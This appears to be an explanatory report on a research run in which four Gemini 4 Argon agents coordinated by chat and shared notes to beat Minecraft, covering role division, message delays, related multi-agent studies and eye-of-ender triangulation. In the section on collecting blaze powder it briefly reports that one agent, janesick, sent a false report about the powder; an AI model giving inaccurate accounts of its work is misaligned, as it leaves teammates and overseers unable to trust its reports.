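# How four Gemini 4 Argon agents divided work and coordinated by text in Minecraft

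## Minecraft, the four agents and their two channels of text

Minecraft is a video game in which players mine blocks, turn them into tools and build with them. Its world is a vast grid of cubes of dirt, stone, ore, wood, water and lava, which the software generates from a random number at the start of each new game. The Swedish company Mojang Studios released the full game in 2011, and it has since sold more than 425 million copies. The game has no compulsory goal, but by convention players complete it by killing the Ender Dragon, a flying monster in a dimension of its own. The Minecraft Wiki's guide *Tutorial:Complete main adventure* follows that convention.

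In October 2026, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu of Google DeepMind reported in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that a team of AI agents had completed the game in this sense. An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal by using tools in a loop, reading each result before it acts again. The researchers ran four copies of one coding agent on Google's model Gemini 4 Argon. Each copy played its own character in a shared world, and the four players were named janesick, gyldenia, auratian and bulicame. A fifth copy, the Observer, checked and reported on the session but never played. The dragon died 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first program ran. The researchers could follow the run on a live dashboard and stop it, but they gave no input while it lasted. The players had no assigned roles and had to coordinate entirely in writing, through the game's chat and shared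 notes.

### From bare hands to the dragon

A new character owns nothing but can break wood with its hands. It can craft the wood into a pickaxe that breaks stone. A stone pickaxe breaks iron ore, and an iron pickaxe breaks diamond ore. All of these materials are found in the Overworld, the dimension where the game starts, which has plains, forests, oceans and caves. The dragon lives in another dimension, the End. Reaching it requires ingredients from a third dimension, the Nether, which is full of lava and hostile creatures.

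Players enter the Nether through a rectangular frame of obsidian, inside which they light a fire with flint and steel. Obsidian is a very hard black rock. Mining it requires a diamond pickaxe, so the games site Twinfinite lists that tool first among its requirements. Players can also make obsidian on the spot by bringing water to lava, which requires a bucket instead of a diamond.

Beyond the portal, the team has to find a Nether fortress. Blazes, flaming monsters that patrol these fortresses, drop blaze rods, which break down into blaze powder. Endermen, tall creatures that teleport, drop ender pearls. One measure of powder and one pearl make an Eye of Ender. When a player throws an eye, it flies towards the nearest stronghold, an underground structure back in the Overworld that holds the portal to the End. The End portal's frame has twelve slots, and the portal opens once every slot holds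 an eye. Twinfinite lists six blaze rods and twelve pearls as the requirement, which implies two measures of powder per rod. A thrown eye sometimes shatters, so a team that throws eyes to find the stronghold should bring a few extra.

The End has ten End crystals on top of obsidian pillars. They heal the dragon, so in practice players have to destroy them before they can kill the dragon. Faldor and colleagues count thirteen dependent steps from the starting point to the dragon's death.

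Four players cannot get through such a chain four times as fast as one, because some steps depend on earlier ones. Before the portal is built, they can divide the work: one gathers food while another digs flint out of gravel and a third mines and smelts iron, because none of these jobs uses what the others produce. The same holds for blaze rods and pearls. If collecting the rods takes time *a* and collecting the pearls takes time *b*, one player needs *a* + *b*, while two players working in parallel need the longer of the two times. But nobody can fight a blaze before there is a portal to the Nether, throw an eye before someone has made one, or enter the End while a slot in the frame is empty. At those points, extra players help only by finishing the current step sooner.

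The players also most need to communicate at these points. Powder and pearls may come from opposite ends of the Nether, but one character needs both in its inventory to craft an eye. A teammate can't make much use of a finished portal without its coordinates. Death makes all of this harder. A character that dies drops everything it was carrying and reappears at its bed, or at the world's starting point if it has none, which may be far away. The dropped items disappear (despawn) after about five minutes.

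DeepMind's server ran Minecraft Java Edition 1.20.4 in survival mode, in a randomly generated world with cheat commands switched off. The difficulty was Easy, on which monsters still attack but do less damage than on Normal or Hard, and hunger cannot kill a character. Blazes do not appear on Peaceful, the next setting down, according to *Tutorial:Complete main adventure*, so Easy is about the lowest difficulty on which a team can take the usual route. The run lasted about 81 in-game days of 20 minutes each.

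### One cycle of play

Each of the four agents acted through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library that lets a program control a Minecraft character and read its surroundings. Unlike a human player, the agents received no image of the game and used no keyboard or mouse.

When its character is short of iron, an agent writes a short program, like the example in Faldor and colleagues that walks the character to certain coordinates and mines every iron ore within 16 blocks. The agent sends the program to the game server through a command-line client, with a time limit of 60 seconds unless it picks another. Mineflayer runs the program, and the character walks and digs. Then the client prints whatever the program logged and returned: the character's position, health and inventory, what it found, or the error that stopped the program. The agent reads this text and writes the next program.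 If the text shows five pieces of iron ore and very little health, the next program might look for food.

The players went through this loop 2,783 times before the win. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, and 22% of the programs ended in an error. Each player had a program running only about 40% of the time and spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing. While a program runs, the character does only what the code says. If a monster appears, the character will fight or flee only if the agent wrote code for that beforehand.

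Each program received the bot (the Mineflayer object that controls the character) with a route-finding plugin already loaded, but no ready-made helper functions. It could not write files or start other processes. It could store values, including functions, on a global object that persisted after the program ended, so an agent could build up its own set of tools for later programs to use.

The agents also did more than write game programs. Each ran on its own cloud machine with tools for software work, including a shell, file editing, a code workspace with version control, and web search. The four players made roughly 24,000 calls to the model up to the win. That is between eight and nine calls per program, a figure calculated here rather than reported in the paper. It suggests that the agents did a fair amount of reading, editing and note-taking between programs.

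Mineflayer provides basic abilities but no strategy. PrismarineJS's documentation, *Mineflayer*, lists looking up blocks, tracking creatures, managing an inventory, crafting, opening chests, digging, building, attacking and chatting. Route-finding comes as a separate plugin, which uses A*, a standard algorithm for finding a short path around obstacles. Language models had played through Mineflayer before in Voyager, a research system that stored its Mineflayer programs in a growing library of skills and followed a curriculum that a language model generated as it went. DeepMind's agents had neither a skill library nor a curriculum, and decided the order of the work themselves.

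Mineflayer gave the agents access to information that a human player doesn't get. A Minecraft server sends each connected client the blocks in the surrounding area, including buried ones. The ordinary game draws only the surfaces in view, but Mineflayer makes all of these blocks available to a program. Its *API* reference lists separate functions for finding the nearest blocks of a given kind and for testing whether the character can see a block, so a program can get the coordinates of diamond ore behind solid rock. The search covers only the part of the world that the server has loaded around the character, so it could not reveal a distant fortress. Faldor and colleagues list access to hidden blocks among the limitations of their result and add that playing from pixels remains much harder.

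Exact coordinates also help teammates give each other directions by text. A player in this run could direct a teammate to a cave by sending three numbers, where a human would have to describe landmarks such as a hill and a river. The teammate could paste the numbers into a program and let the plugin work out the route.

### Chat, notes and a limited context

Chat is the game's own text channel. A message from one player reaches all the others and appears in the output of the next program each of them runs. According to Mineflayer's reference, chat messages are public and limited to 256 characters in recent versions of the game, and the library splits anything longer into several messages. A single message has room for a warning, a location and perhaps a reason.

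The agents could act in the game only by writing programs, so each chat message was a line of code. An agent could therefore write a message announcing success into a program before the attempt began. Unless the agent also wrote a check, the program would send the message when it reached that line, even if the attempt had failed.

Each agent had a persistent memory outside the game, with a private part and a shared part that the whole team could read. Notes could be longer than chat messages, and an agent could return to them hours later.

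The agents needed such notes because a language model can use only what it learned in training and the text it receives at each call, its context. Over a long job the context fills up. DeepMind's agent then compacts it, replacing the long history with a shorter version that leaves out details. Faldor and colleagues instructed the agents to keep in memory anything that had to survive a compaction, such as work in progress and next steps.

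The counts of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, indicate how much earlier text had to be dropped. DeepMind reports that up to the win, the players processed about 1.35 billion input tokens over 24,000 calls and generated about 16 million tokens. Dividing these totals gives about 56,000 input tokens per call and 4 million generated tokens per player. A typical call therefore held only a small fraction of what a player had written since the start, even without counting what it had read.

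A teammate's chat message enters the context with a program's output, and it too may be gone after the next compaction. The server kept a log of the chat, and DeepMind told the players where to find the server's records, so they could still recover an old message, but it was simpler to write down the important ones.

### What DeepMind told the players

The instructions about the game were one paragraph long. The agents' objective, and the only criterion, was to defeat the Ender Dragon, starting from the spawn point of a shared survival world. They could use any means within the rules of survival mode. The paragraph's only clause on teamwork was "the players decide how to share the work". A brief note added that the agents were a team of four and listed the other members.

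There was also a technical description of the environment, covering how to run code with the bot, how the chat works, where the server keeps its records and where to find Mineflayer's documentation. It included no game strategy, which the agents needed less than a newcomer would because Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer in training.

The rest was general guidance that the agent gets in any environment. DeepMind told the players to observe before acting and to verify the result afterwards. It told them to build and refine their own tools wherever manual work was slow or unreliable, and to test each new tool on a short task before relying on it. They were to record mechanics, strategies and workarounds in memory so that the same obstacle would not hold them up twice. DeepMind also told them to keep working while background jobs ran, to be honest about their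 actions and outcomes, and to pursue the objective instead of exploiting flaws in the environment or its evaluation.

The players kept notes, wrote reusable functions and corrected their own errors, as one would expect from this list of instructions, although DeepMind did not specify what to record or which tools to make. But the instructions did not mention roles, shared chests or recovering a dead teammate's belongings. The players came up with these themselves, presumably with help from the human writing about Minecraft and teams in the model's training data.

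### How long a message waited

The four players exchanged 229 chat messages before the dragon died. Faldor and colleagues report that total, the number of programs (2,783) and the length of the run (27 hours and 14 minutes); the rates below are derived from those figures. The run comes to about 392,000 player-seconds, or one program per player roughly every 140 seconds. A program was running 40% of the time, so an average cycle had about 56 seconds of action and 84 seconds of reading, thinking and writing. The median program ran for only 33.5 seconds, so a minority of long programs must pull the average up.

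Messages were sparse, averaging a little over eight an hour for the whole team, or one for every twelve programs. That count excludes whatever the players wrote in the shared memory, and an average over the whole run doesn't show when messages were more frequent. In the opening minutes, for example, one player answered another within a minute.

The recipient's agent reads chat only when a program returns its output. A message that arrives just before then waits a few seconds, but one that arrives just after waits a full cycle, while the agent reads the output, thinks, writes another program and runs it. A cycle takes 140 seconds on average and can take several minutes if the program is long. If every cycle lasted exactly 140 seconds, a message sent at a random moment would wait 70 seconds on average. Real cycles vary in length, and the average wait is longer because a random message is more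 likely to fall in a long cycle. For a mean cycle *T* with standard deviation *s*, the average wait is *T*/2 + *s*²/(2*T*). If *s* were as large as *T*, the average wait would be 140 seconds.

An agent could shorten the wait by setting a low time limit. It would then hear from its teammates more often, but would have to break its work into smaller pieces. It could also write a program that listens for chat as it runs. The PrismarineJS documentation includes a bot of a few lines that repeats every message as soon as it arrives. But such a program can respond only in ways the agent wrote in advance, so it is of little help with unexpected news.

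Delays of this size hardly matter for a job that takes an hour, but they matter a good deal when a character has just died and its dropped belongings will disappear in five minutes. The dead player's own agent may not learn of the death until its program returns, and it then has to write another program to post the location. If a teammate reads that message 140 seconds later, almost half of the five minutes has passed before the teammate starts moving.

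## Agreeing who does what in the first two hours

The team had stone tools six minutes after the first program ran, before the players had discussed how to share the work. Four minutes later, janesick proposed a division of labor in the chat. Within a minute, auratian answered with a different plan, and gyldenia replied "Copy that!". Faldor and colleagues report that the players then settled quickly into roles. gyldenia scouted for food, beds and flint, bulicame went underground for diamonds, janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared the Nether portal.

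This split suited the early game because all four players could start at once in different places. Only diamond mining depended on another player's work. bulicame could dig down and search for diamonds straight away, but needed an iron pickaxe to mine any, and iron tools were now janesick's job.

The team had iron tools and a bucket at 14 minutes, only four minutes after janesick's proposal. Each player averaged one program every 140 seconds over the run, so by this report's calculation each had time for fewer than two programs in those four minutes. Somebody had probably been mining iron before the discussion started, so the agreement may partly have confirmed what the players were already doing.

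auratian's quick answer also owed something to timing, because auratian's program must have ended soon after the proposal arrived. If auratian had been in the middle of a long walk, the others could have set off on janesick's plan before a second one existed.

### Building the Nether portal

The team reached its next milestone 50 minutes after the iron tools, when it made flint and steel to light the portal 1 hour and 4 minutes into the run. The recipe takes one iron ingot and one piece of flint, which drops from about one in ten gravel blocks. Iron had been available since minute 14, so the team was either short of flint or in no hurry, since flint and steel is of little use until there is a portal frame to light. The milestone times aren't enough to tell which.

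At least three players helped build the portal. auratian found 55 blocks of lava in the village where the team had set up its first base. Only still lava turns into obsidian, but the smallest working frame takes just ten blocks of obsidian, so the village had plenty even if much of the lava was flowing. gyldenia gathered bread, flint and buckets. janesick placed the last block of obsidian, and two seconds later auratian lit the frame, 1 hour and 42 minutes into the run.

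bulicame's diamonds probably went into the portal too. The team could have cast every block in position with buckets of lava and water, but Faldor and colleagues describe janesick placing the last block, which suggests obsidian mined with a diamond pickaxe. They also list diamonds among the things the team had within two hours.

The fire came two seconds after the last block, too soon to have been coordinated by chat. Almost certainly, auratian already had a program running beside the frame that either watched for the last block or kept trying the lighter. Mineflayer makes this easy because a program can check the blocks around its character as often as needed. So besides using chat and notes, the players could coordinate by waiting for a change in the shared world.

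The portal was auratian's job, but janesick finished the frame. By then the team had its iron tools, so janesick had less to do at the furnace and could help elsewhere. Each player started in the role agreed in chat but could still take up a teammate's task.

The agents lit the portal 92 minutes after janesick's proposal. The whole opening took about 6% of the run, again by this report's own calculation.

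### What the players did later, and how much they wrote

Faldor and colleagues write that each agent "settled into a role". The table shows each agent's jobs in the first hour and its later work, along with the number of programs it ran and chat messages it sent before the win. The last column was calculated for this report from the two before it.

| Player | First job | Later work | Programs | Messages | Messages per 100 programs |
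|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| janesick | Iron and tools | Found the Nether fortress and located the stronghold | 646 | 50 | 7.7 |
| gyldenia | Food, beds and flint | Gathered supplies and destroyed End crystals | 727 | 79 | 10.9 |
| auratian | Nether portal | Worked out how to reach the End crystals | 735 | 53 | 7.2 |
| bulicame | Diamonds | Helped build shelters for hunting Endermen and struck the final blow | 675 | 47 | 7.0 |

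The four agents ran similar numbers of programs. auratian ran the most, 14% more than janesick, who ran the fewest. This rules out one agent having done nearly everything, but it is weak evidence about roles. All four used the same model and client, so they would have gone through the cycle of writing, running and reading at a similar pace whether they had different jobs or the same one. A program also counts once whether it mines a single block or fights for a full minute. On average, janesick ran one program every 152 seconds and auratian ran one every 133 seconds, a difference that slightly longer programs would explain.

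Messages were divided less evenly, because gyldenia sent 79 while the other three players sent between 47 and 53 each. If each message had been equally likely to come from any of the four, a spread this wide would occur about once in a hundred runs, according to a chi-square test done for this report. But the test assumes that messages are independent, and they aren't, because a warning prompts replies and a line of code inside a loop can post the same text several times.

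A plausible reason gyldenia sent more messages is that it was supplying the team, and the others could use the food and buckets only if they knew where to find them. But it may just have been more inclined to report. Sorting the messages by purpose would help distinguish these explanations.

The players' actions are better evidence, and they are mixed. gyldenia's work on supplies looks like a lasting role. bulicame moved from diamonds to Enderman shelters to the dragon, tasks with little in common. A few hours after the portal, gyldenia, auratian and bulicame were all hunting Endermen while janesick looked for blazes.

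Researchers had already used games to test how language models coordinate. The earlier work that Faldor and colleagues cite includes *MindAgent* (2024) by Gong and colleagues and *Project Sid* (2024) by the AI company Altera. *Project Sid* also took place in Minecraft, and nobody assigned the agents roles. They had identical personalities and the same goal, which was to survive together and create an efficient village. They took up work as farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths. Altera counted the actions of the agents in each role across three simulations with 30 agents each, and found that most types of action were done largely by agents in a single role.

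The same method would work for DeepMind's run, since the researchers recorded every program and its output. Someone could count how often each player mined, smelted, fought or carried goods each hour, and see whether the differences between players lasted.

*Project Sid* also used entropy to measure how widely a society's agents were spread across roles. If *pᵢ* is the share of agents in role *i*, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*. It is zero when every agent has the same role and highest when agents are spread evenly across roles. For the four Minecraft agents, the entropy is 2 bits after the opening chat, when each has a different job, which is the maximum for four jobs. It falls to 0.81 bits during the Enderman hunt, when three agents share one job and the fourth has another. The exact figures depend on what counts as a separate job, but the agents were clearly less spread out during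 the hunt.

Such a fall doesn't necessarily mean the team had become worse organized, because most jobs on the way to the dragon are temporary. Once everyone has iron tools, a toolmaker has little left to do, and three hunters may collect pearls faster than one. Lasting roles make sense in a village, which needs farmers every day.

### Peers, leaders and fixed roles

DeepMind left the agents to decide how to share the work, and they did so as peers. It could instead have put one agent in charge or written a role into each agent's starting instructions.

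*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues, distinguishes the first two arrangements by their communication (passing messages) and coordination (steering the work). In a centralized team, a lead agent called an orchestrator splits up the task and monitors progress, and the workers exchange findings with it. Peers communicate and coordinate through the same messages, which they use to share information and decide what to do next. For example, if a player posts that a village contains lava, the others have a reason to build the portal there.

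When roles are fixed in advance, a human designer divides the work. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) gives two well-known examples from software development. ChatDev assigns its agents engineering roles in a sequential pipeline, and MetaGPT turns standard operating procedures into rules for how agents hand over work. Designers had some reason to prefer such structures, because equal agents that had to work out their own coordination had "limited success" in earlier studies, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

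Letting agents choose their own tasks can make a team slower and more prone to errors. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which teams of one to five identical agents worked on programming projects of twenty subtasks each, such as writing a library of mathematical functions. In one version the researchers assigned the subtasks beforehand, and in the other the agents claimed subtasks themselves while exchanging messages. The median speedup, meaning the time a single agent needed divided by the time the team needed, was 1.36 with preassigned work and 0.88 with self-assigned work, so the typical self-assigning team was slower than one agent alone. It also failed 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for the preassigned teams.

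The difference was especially large when most subtasks were independent of one another, even though independent work should be the easiest to share. Good assignment saves the most time on such work, so a team loses the most there by arguing over who does what or by doing things twice. The opening of Minecraft is this kind of work.

The experiment's results apply only partly to the Minecraft team, because the preassigned teams had no live leader. The researchers divided the work themselves, knowing exactly which subtasks depended on which, so the agents spent no time on it. A leader inside the game would have had to read reports, write orders and wait for the others to see them, with a delay of a minute or more each way.

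Duplicated work is also usually less harmful in Minecraft than in programming. If two programmers write the same file, one version erases the other, but if two Minecraft players both mine iron, the team has twice as much and can probably use it. Duplication is a bigger problem in Minecraft when the team needs something only once, such as a portal, or when it sends two players on the same long search.

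Dochkina's experiment compared more ways of dividing the work, and the best and worst results both came from versions in which agents chose their own roles. In the centralized version, one agent analyzed the task and gave every other agent a role. In the version she calls Sequential, the agents took turns in a fixed order. Each saw the finished contributions of those before it, then chose a role or sat out. In Shared, all agents chose at the same moment, knowing only which roles they had held in earlier tasks. In a fourth version, they all announced their intentions at once before choosing.

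A separate language model scored the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1. In a pilot with eight agents, taking turns scored 0.724, the coordinator 0.640, announcing intentions 0.510 and choosing blindly 0.503. In a larger test with 16 agents, taking turns beat the coordinator by 12% to 14% on each of three stronger models. Dochkina attributes the low score for choosing blindly to duplicated roles, since no agent could see what the others were picking.

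This fits with Mieczkowski and colleagues' result better than it first appears. Their self-assigning agents interfered with each other because several acted on shared files at once. Dochkina's best teams avoided this because only one agent chose at a time. The advantage seems to come from knowing what the others have done, and a leader is only one way to provide that knowledge.

The Minecraft chat falls somewhere between Dochkina's versions. janesick wrote first, and auratian and gyldenia could read the proposal before they answered, as in a system of turns, but the proposal described intentions rather than finished work. Dochkina argues that finished work is a better guide because intentions may change, and the low score for announcing intentions supports her. Ten minutes into the game, the players had little finished work to show each other, though later they could point to a lit portal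 or a full chest.

Taking turns at the work itself would have been a poor method for Minecraft. Dochkina's agents wrote contributions to a joint solution, such as a plan for moving a company to a new security system, and each could wait for the one before. If four Minecraft players did the same, only one character would be working at a time. They could take turns choosing jobs, which takes a minute, but then had to work in parallel.

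Whether a leader would have helped also depends on what the team lacked. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) draws on research into human teams to argue that a leader helps only by supplying something the team otherwise lacks, and that capable members with clear tasks may not need one. The Minecraft players had one clear goal, and all four ran on a model that already knew the usual route to the dragon, so nobody had to explain why the team needed obsidian.

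Dochkina's results also support this. The stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did 3.5% better when agents chose their own roles than when roles were fixed, while the weaker GLM-5 did 9.6% worse. Gemini 4 Argon is a later model than either, so DeepMind's team could reasonably expect free choice to work.

Identical agents also avoid one weakness of leaderless teams, at least at first. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that self-organizing teams consistently did worse than their best member, by up to 41.1% on machine-learning benchmarks, even when they were told who the expert was. The teams could identify the expert but failed to use the expertise. Four copies of Gemini 4 Argon start without an expert among them. Hours later, though, one has seen the fortress and another has learned how a tool misbehaves, so the team has to use knowledge that only one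 member holds.

### How agreement among peers can fail

Rival plans are the most immediate danger, and this team had two within a minute. If one player reads both plans before acting, while another reads only the first and starts a long program, they may both leave to do the same job. A reply like "Copy that!" doesn't help much unless everyone knows which plan it refers to, and when messages are delayed, their order may not make this clear. Players can guard against this by naming the job they are taking, because "I am getting flint" makes sense under any plan. They could also agree beforehand that the latest plan replaces earlier ones.

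When two players do the same job, another job usually goes undone because nobody is left to do it. If four players each picked one of four jobs at random, without communicating, only 24 of the 4⁴ = 256 possible assignments would cover every job, a chance of about 9%. An average of 4 × (3/4)⁴ ≈ 1.3 jobs would have nobody on them.

Copies of one model may divide work less well than if they chose jobs at random. Given the same instructions and a similar situation, they are likely to judge the same job most urgent, and all four might go for iron. Differences in position and inventory would make their choices differ somewhat, as would the randomness in the model's output. A proposal that assigns each job to a named agent solves the problem more reliably, even if it isn't the best possible plan. The agents' instructions included their teammates' names, so any of them could write such a proposal.

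Mieczkowski and colleagues observed such collisions in their self-assigning teams. Agents edited the same file at the same time, or overwrote a file that a teammate had finished in an earlier round. Some started a subtask before anyone had finished the one it depended on, like walking to the obsidian in Minecraft without a diamond pickaxe. The teams also had more idle rounds, in which agents exchanged messages but finished no work.

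The Minecraft players averaged about two chat messages an hour each, so they can't have lost much time there to that kind of discussion. But when a player says little about its current job, the others may have to guess whether anyone is doing it.

A task can also be left undone after the work has been divided, because the player responsible has died or is stuck. Self-assignment helps here because another player can take over. In the programming experiment, self-assigning agents that finished early could take on work that slower ones had not reached. The slowest agent lagged behind the average by a median of 1.42 seconds per round in self-assigning teams, compared with 2.64 seconds in preassigned ones. These delays are tiny compared with an hour's walk through the Nether, but janesick was able to complete auratian's frame for the same reason. With strictly fixed roles, a player who had finished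 their own job would have had to wait for new orders.

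## Collecting the ingredients and finding the End portal

Once the Nether portal was lit, the team could start collecting blaze powder and ender pearls, the two ingredients of an Eye of Ender. janesick went to look for a Nether fortress and its blazes, while gyldenia, auratian and bulicame built low shelters for hunting Endermen. According to Faldor and colleagues' timeline, the team found a fortress at 2 hours and 57 minutes, got its first pearls nine minutes later, and got its first blaze rods at 4 hours and 17 minutes.

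Sending one player for the rods and three for the pearls made sense. The team needed only about six rods and one fortress to get them from, though fortresses are hard to find. Endermen live in all three dimensions and are easy to find, but one killed with an ordinary weapon drops half a pearl on average, according to a copy of the Minecraft Wiki at wiki.ronlab.site. Twelve pearls therefore take about 24 kills, which three hunters can share without getting in each other's way.

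An Enderman leaves players alone until one of them attacks it or looks at its eyes from within 64 blocks for a quarter of a second. It then chases that player, teleporting as it goes, and hits hard. The Minecraft Wiki recommends shelters with a ceiling two blocks high. A player's character is a little under two blocks tall and fits inside, but an Enderman is almost three blocks tall and can neither walk nor teleport in. It ends up standing at the edge, where the character can hit its legs from slightly farther away than it can hit back. The same page suggests surrounding oneself with water, which hurts Endermen, but water evaporates in the Nether, where a stone roof still works.

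The roof also helped because the players' characters stood still more than half the time while the agents read and wrote. In the open, an angry Enderman would have had more than a minute to hit an idle character. Under the roof, the agent could take its time writing the next program, safe from Endermen, though smaller monsters could still walk in.

### Pearls in a chest, powder on the way home

Five and a half hours into the run, the agents had 15 pearls in a shared chest, enough for the twelve slots of the End portal with three to spare. Endermen drop half a pearl per kill on average, so the agents had killed about 30 of them, or one every five minutes since the first pearls (this report's estimate from the drop rate and the timeline).

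A chest holds 27 stacks of items, and any player can open it. Items in a chest don't despawn, and they stay there if the player who collected them dies. The chest also saved the players from having to meet. To hand over pearls directly, two characters have to be in the same place at the same time, and because the agents read chat only between programs, arranging that could take several messages and several minutes each way. With a chest, one player can leave the pearls and another can fetch them an hour later, as long as somebody has written down where the chest is. If a player takes the pearls without updating the notes, a teammate finds out only on opening the empty chest.

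The powder took much longer. The team made its first Eyes of Ender at 10 hours and 43 minutes, almost six and a half hours after getting its first blaze rods. It spent most of that time getting powder home from the fortress, and lost some of it to a Ghast and fire on the way. A Ghast is a large floating Nether monster that shoots exploding fireballs. Because of the attack, the team wrote down a rule for later trips. One of janesick's reports about the powder was also false, so the others could not always rely on what they heard about it.

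These losses were worse than an ordinary death, after which somebody can usually go back for the dropped items. Players can also have more than the timer's five minutes to do so. As wiki.ronlab.site's *Item (entity)* explains, the timer counts 6,000 game ticks, but only while the server has the surrounding chunk (a column of the world 16 blocks on each side) loaded and active. When nobody is near, the server unloads the chunk and the timer stops. If a player died alone in the Nether and reappeared in the Overworld, the powder could still be there when someone returned hours later.

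The team has no such chance when items fall into fire or are caught in an explosion. Dropped items have practically no health, so the slightest damage destroys them, and a burning item lasts a few seconds at most. If a fireball kills the carrier and sets the ground alight, the powder may be gone before any agent reads that the carrier is dead. Better messages can't prevent this, so the team could only avoid it by taking a safer route or leaving some of the powder in a chest before setting out.

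The players died 605 times before the dragon was killed, an average of one death per player about every 11 minutes. At that rate, a character would have survived a ten-minute walk home through the Nether only about 40% of the time. This report's rough estimate probably overstates the risk at this stage, because the average includes almost 14 hours of later fighting in the End. But even half that death rate would explain several failed deliveries.

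Keeping the pearls in a chest limited the damage, because the team lost only powder on each failed trip home. Players can craft an eye anywhere, so the hunters could have carried their pearls to the fortress and had janesick make the eyes there, but then the team would have lost pearls on every failed trip too.

The delay also shows the limits of dividing the work this way. From five and a half hours onwards, blaze powder was the only ingredient missing for the eyes of ender, so more pearls were useful only as spares. The best use of the three Enderman hunters at that point was to help janesick by guarding the route, fighting blazes or carrying some of the load.

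### Where two lines cross

Once the team had eyes of ender, it could look for the stronghold. A thrown eye flies about 12 blocks towards the stronghold and hovers briefly. It then either drops to the ground, where the player can pick it up again, or shatters, which happens in 20% of throws according to wiki.ronlab.site's *Eye of Ender*. The throw shows the stronghold's direction but not its distance. Many human players walk in that direction and throw another eye every few hundred blocks until one dives into the ground.

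janesick, who located the stronghold, had a program calculate the position from two throws. Each throw defines a ray, a line that starts at the throwing point and runs on in the direction in which the eye flew. If both eyes fly towards the same target, the target lies where the two rays cross. Surveyors call the method triangulation. It costs 0.4 eyes on average, and the player can head straight for the target afterwards.

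Minecraft gives positions on the map as two numbers, *x* for blocks east of the world's center and *z* for blocks south of it. Let the first throw start at the point *P* and go in the direction *u*, and let the second start at *Q* and go in the direction *v*, where *u* and *v* are arrows one block long. Every point on the first ray has the form *P* + *s·u*, where *s* is the distance from *P*, and every point on the second has the form *Q* + *t·v*. At the crossing the two are equal:

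*P* + *s·u* = *Q* + *t·v*

For two arrows *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂) and *b* = (*b*₁, *b*₂), define *a* × *b* = *a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁. This number is zero when the arrows are parallel. Applying it with *v* to both sides removes *t*, and what remains is

*s* = ((*Q* − *P*) × *v*) / (*u* × *v*)

The crossing is then *P* + *s·u*. A program needs only a few lines for this.

Faldor and colleagues print the first ray and the result, so a reader can check one against the other. The first ray starts at (17.5, −164.5) and has the direction (0.3237, −0.9461), about 19 degrees east of due north. The program put the crossing at (432, −1376). Going 1,280.5 blocks along the ray gives

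17.5 + 1,280.5 × 0.3237 = 432.0

−164.5 − 1,280.5 × 0.9461 = −1,376.0

The first ray passes within a few centimeters of the crossing, which is as close as a direction with four decimals can confirm. (A block is one meter wide.)

But the portal room was at (463, −1406), 31 m east and 30 m north of the crossing, so the crossing was off by about 43 m. The room was 38 m farther along the first ray than the crossing and 20 m to the right of that ray.

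Triangulation has a well-known weakness that could produce a miss of this size. If the second throw comes from a place close to the first, the rays are almost parallel. Two almost parallel lines stay near each other for a long way on both sides of the crossing, so a slight turn of either one moves the crossing a long way. For unit arrows, *u* × *v* has the size of sin *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the rays. If the second direction is wrong by a small angle *ε* (in radians), the second ray misses the target sideways by about *t·ε*, and the crossing slides along the first ray by about

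*t·ε* / sin *θ*

Suppose a player is 1,280 m from the target and makes the second throw 100 m to the side of the first. The two lines then meet at an angle of about 4.5 degrees. An error of a tenth of a degree in the second direction moves that line sideways by just over 2 m at the target, but it moves the crossing point by almost 29 m. If the player walks 1,280 m to the side before throwing again, the lines meet at 45 degrees and the same error moves the crossing point by only about 4.5 m. A player triangulating over a long distance should therefore walk far across the line of the first throw, not along it.

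A poor angle could explain the 38 m error along the first ray, but not the 20 m error to the side. The crossing always lies on the first ray, however bad the second one is, so a sideways error must come from the first ray's direction. That direction would have to be wrong by 0.85 degrees to cause a 20 m error over 1,300 m. A person reading an angle off the screen might make such an error, but a program gets the eye's position from the server to a fraction of a block.

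The explanation is that eyes of ender lead to a point near the stronghold's starting staircase, not to the portal room. The staircase is four blocks east and four blocks south of the corner of its chunk. According to a report in Mojang's bug tracker, *Eyes of Ender and "/locate structure stronghold" point to the corner*, the eyes have led to that corner since version 1.19. The report lists 1.20.4, the version on DeepMind's server, among those affected.

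The crossing fits this exactly. Chunk corners lie at multiples of 16, and 432 = 27 × 16 while −1376 = −86 × 16. Only one block position in 256 is a chunk corner, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. janesick's program may have rounded its result to the nearest corner, but even so the first ray runs through that corner to within centimeters. The 43 m are then no measuring error. They are the distance from the point that the eyes aim at to the portal room. (The comparison with the chunk grid, like the other checks on the rays, was made here.)

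The layout of strongholds supports the same conclusion. The staircase should be at (436, −1372), also about 43 m from the portal room. According to wiki.ronlab.site's *Stronghold/Structure/Portal Room*, the portal room is never within five rooms of the starting staircase, and according to the Minecraft Wiki, rooms can extend up to 112 blocks from it, so a gap of 43 m is ordinary.

The eyes don't indicate the stronghold's depth either. In versions since 1.19 they always lead to height 0, as mojira.dev's *Eye of ender doesn't point toward correct y-level of stronghold* describes, and this portal room was at height −30. A human player who dug straight down at the crossing might have missed the stronghold. The 43 m distance was less of a problem for the agents because, once a character stood near the crossing, Mineflayer's block search could return the coordinates of the portal frame, even through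 rock.

The team was also fairly lucky with the distance. The three strongholds nearest the world's center lie 1,280 to 2,816 blocks from it, according to wiki.ronlab.site, and this portal room was about 1,480 blocks from the center. A character can walk from the first throwing point to the crossing in about five minutes on open ground.

### Twelve eyes in the water

Before the team could use its twelve eyes, auratian drowned while carrying all of them, eight meters from bulicame. Two teammates sent bulicame the location and the deadline for reaching it, and bulicame collected all twelve with two and a half minutes left.

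If the team had lost them, it would have needed up to twelve more pearls (about 24 more Endermen) and six more blaze rods. Getting the first powder home had taken more than six hours.

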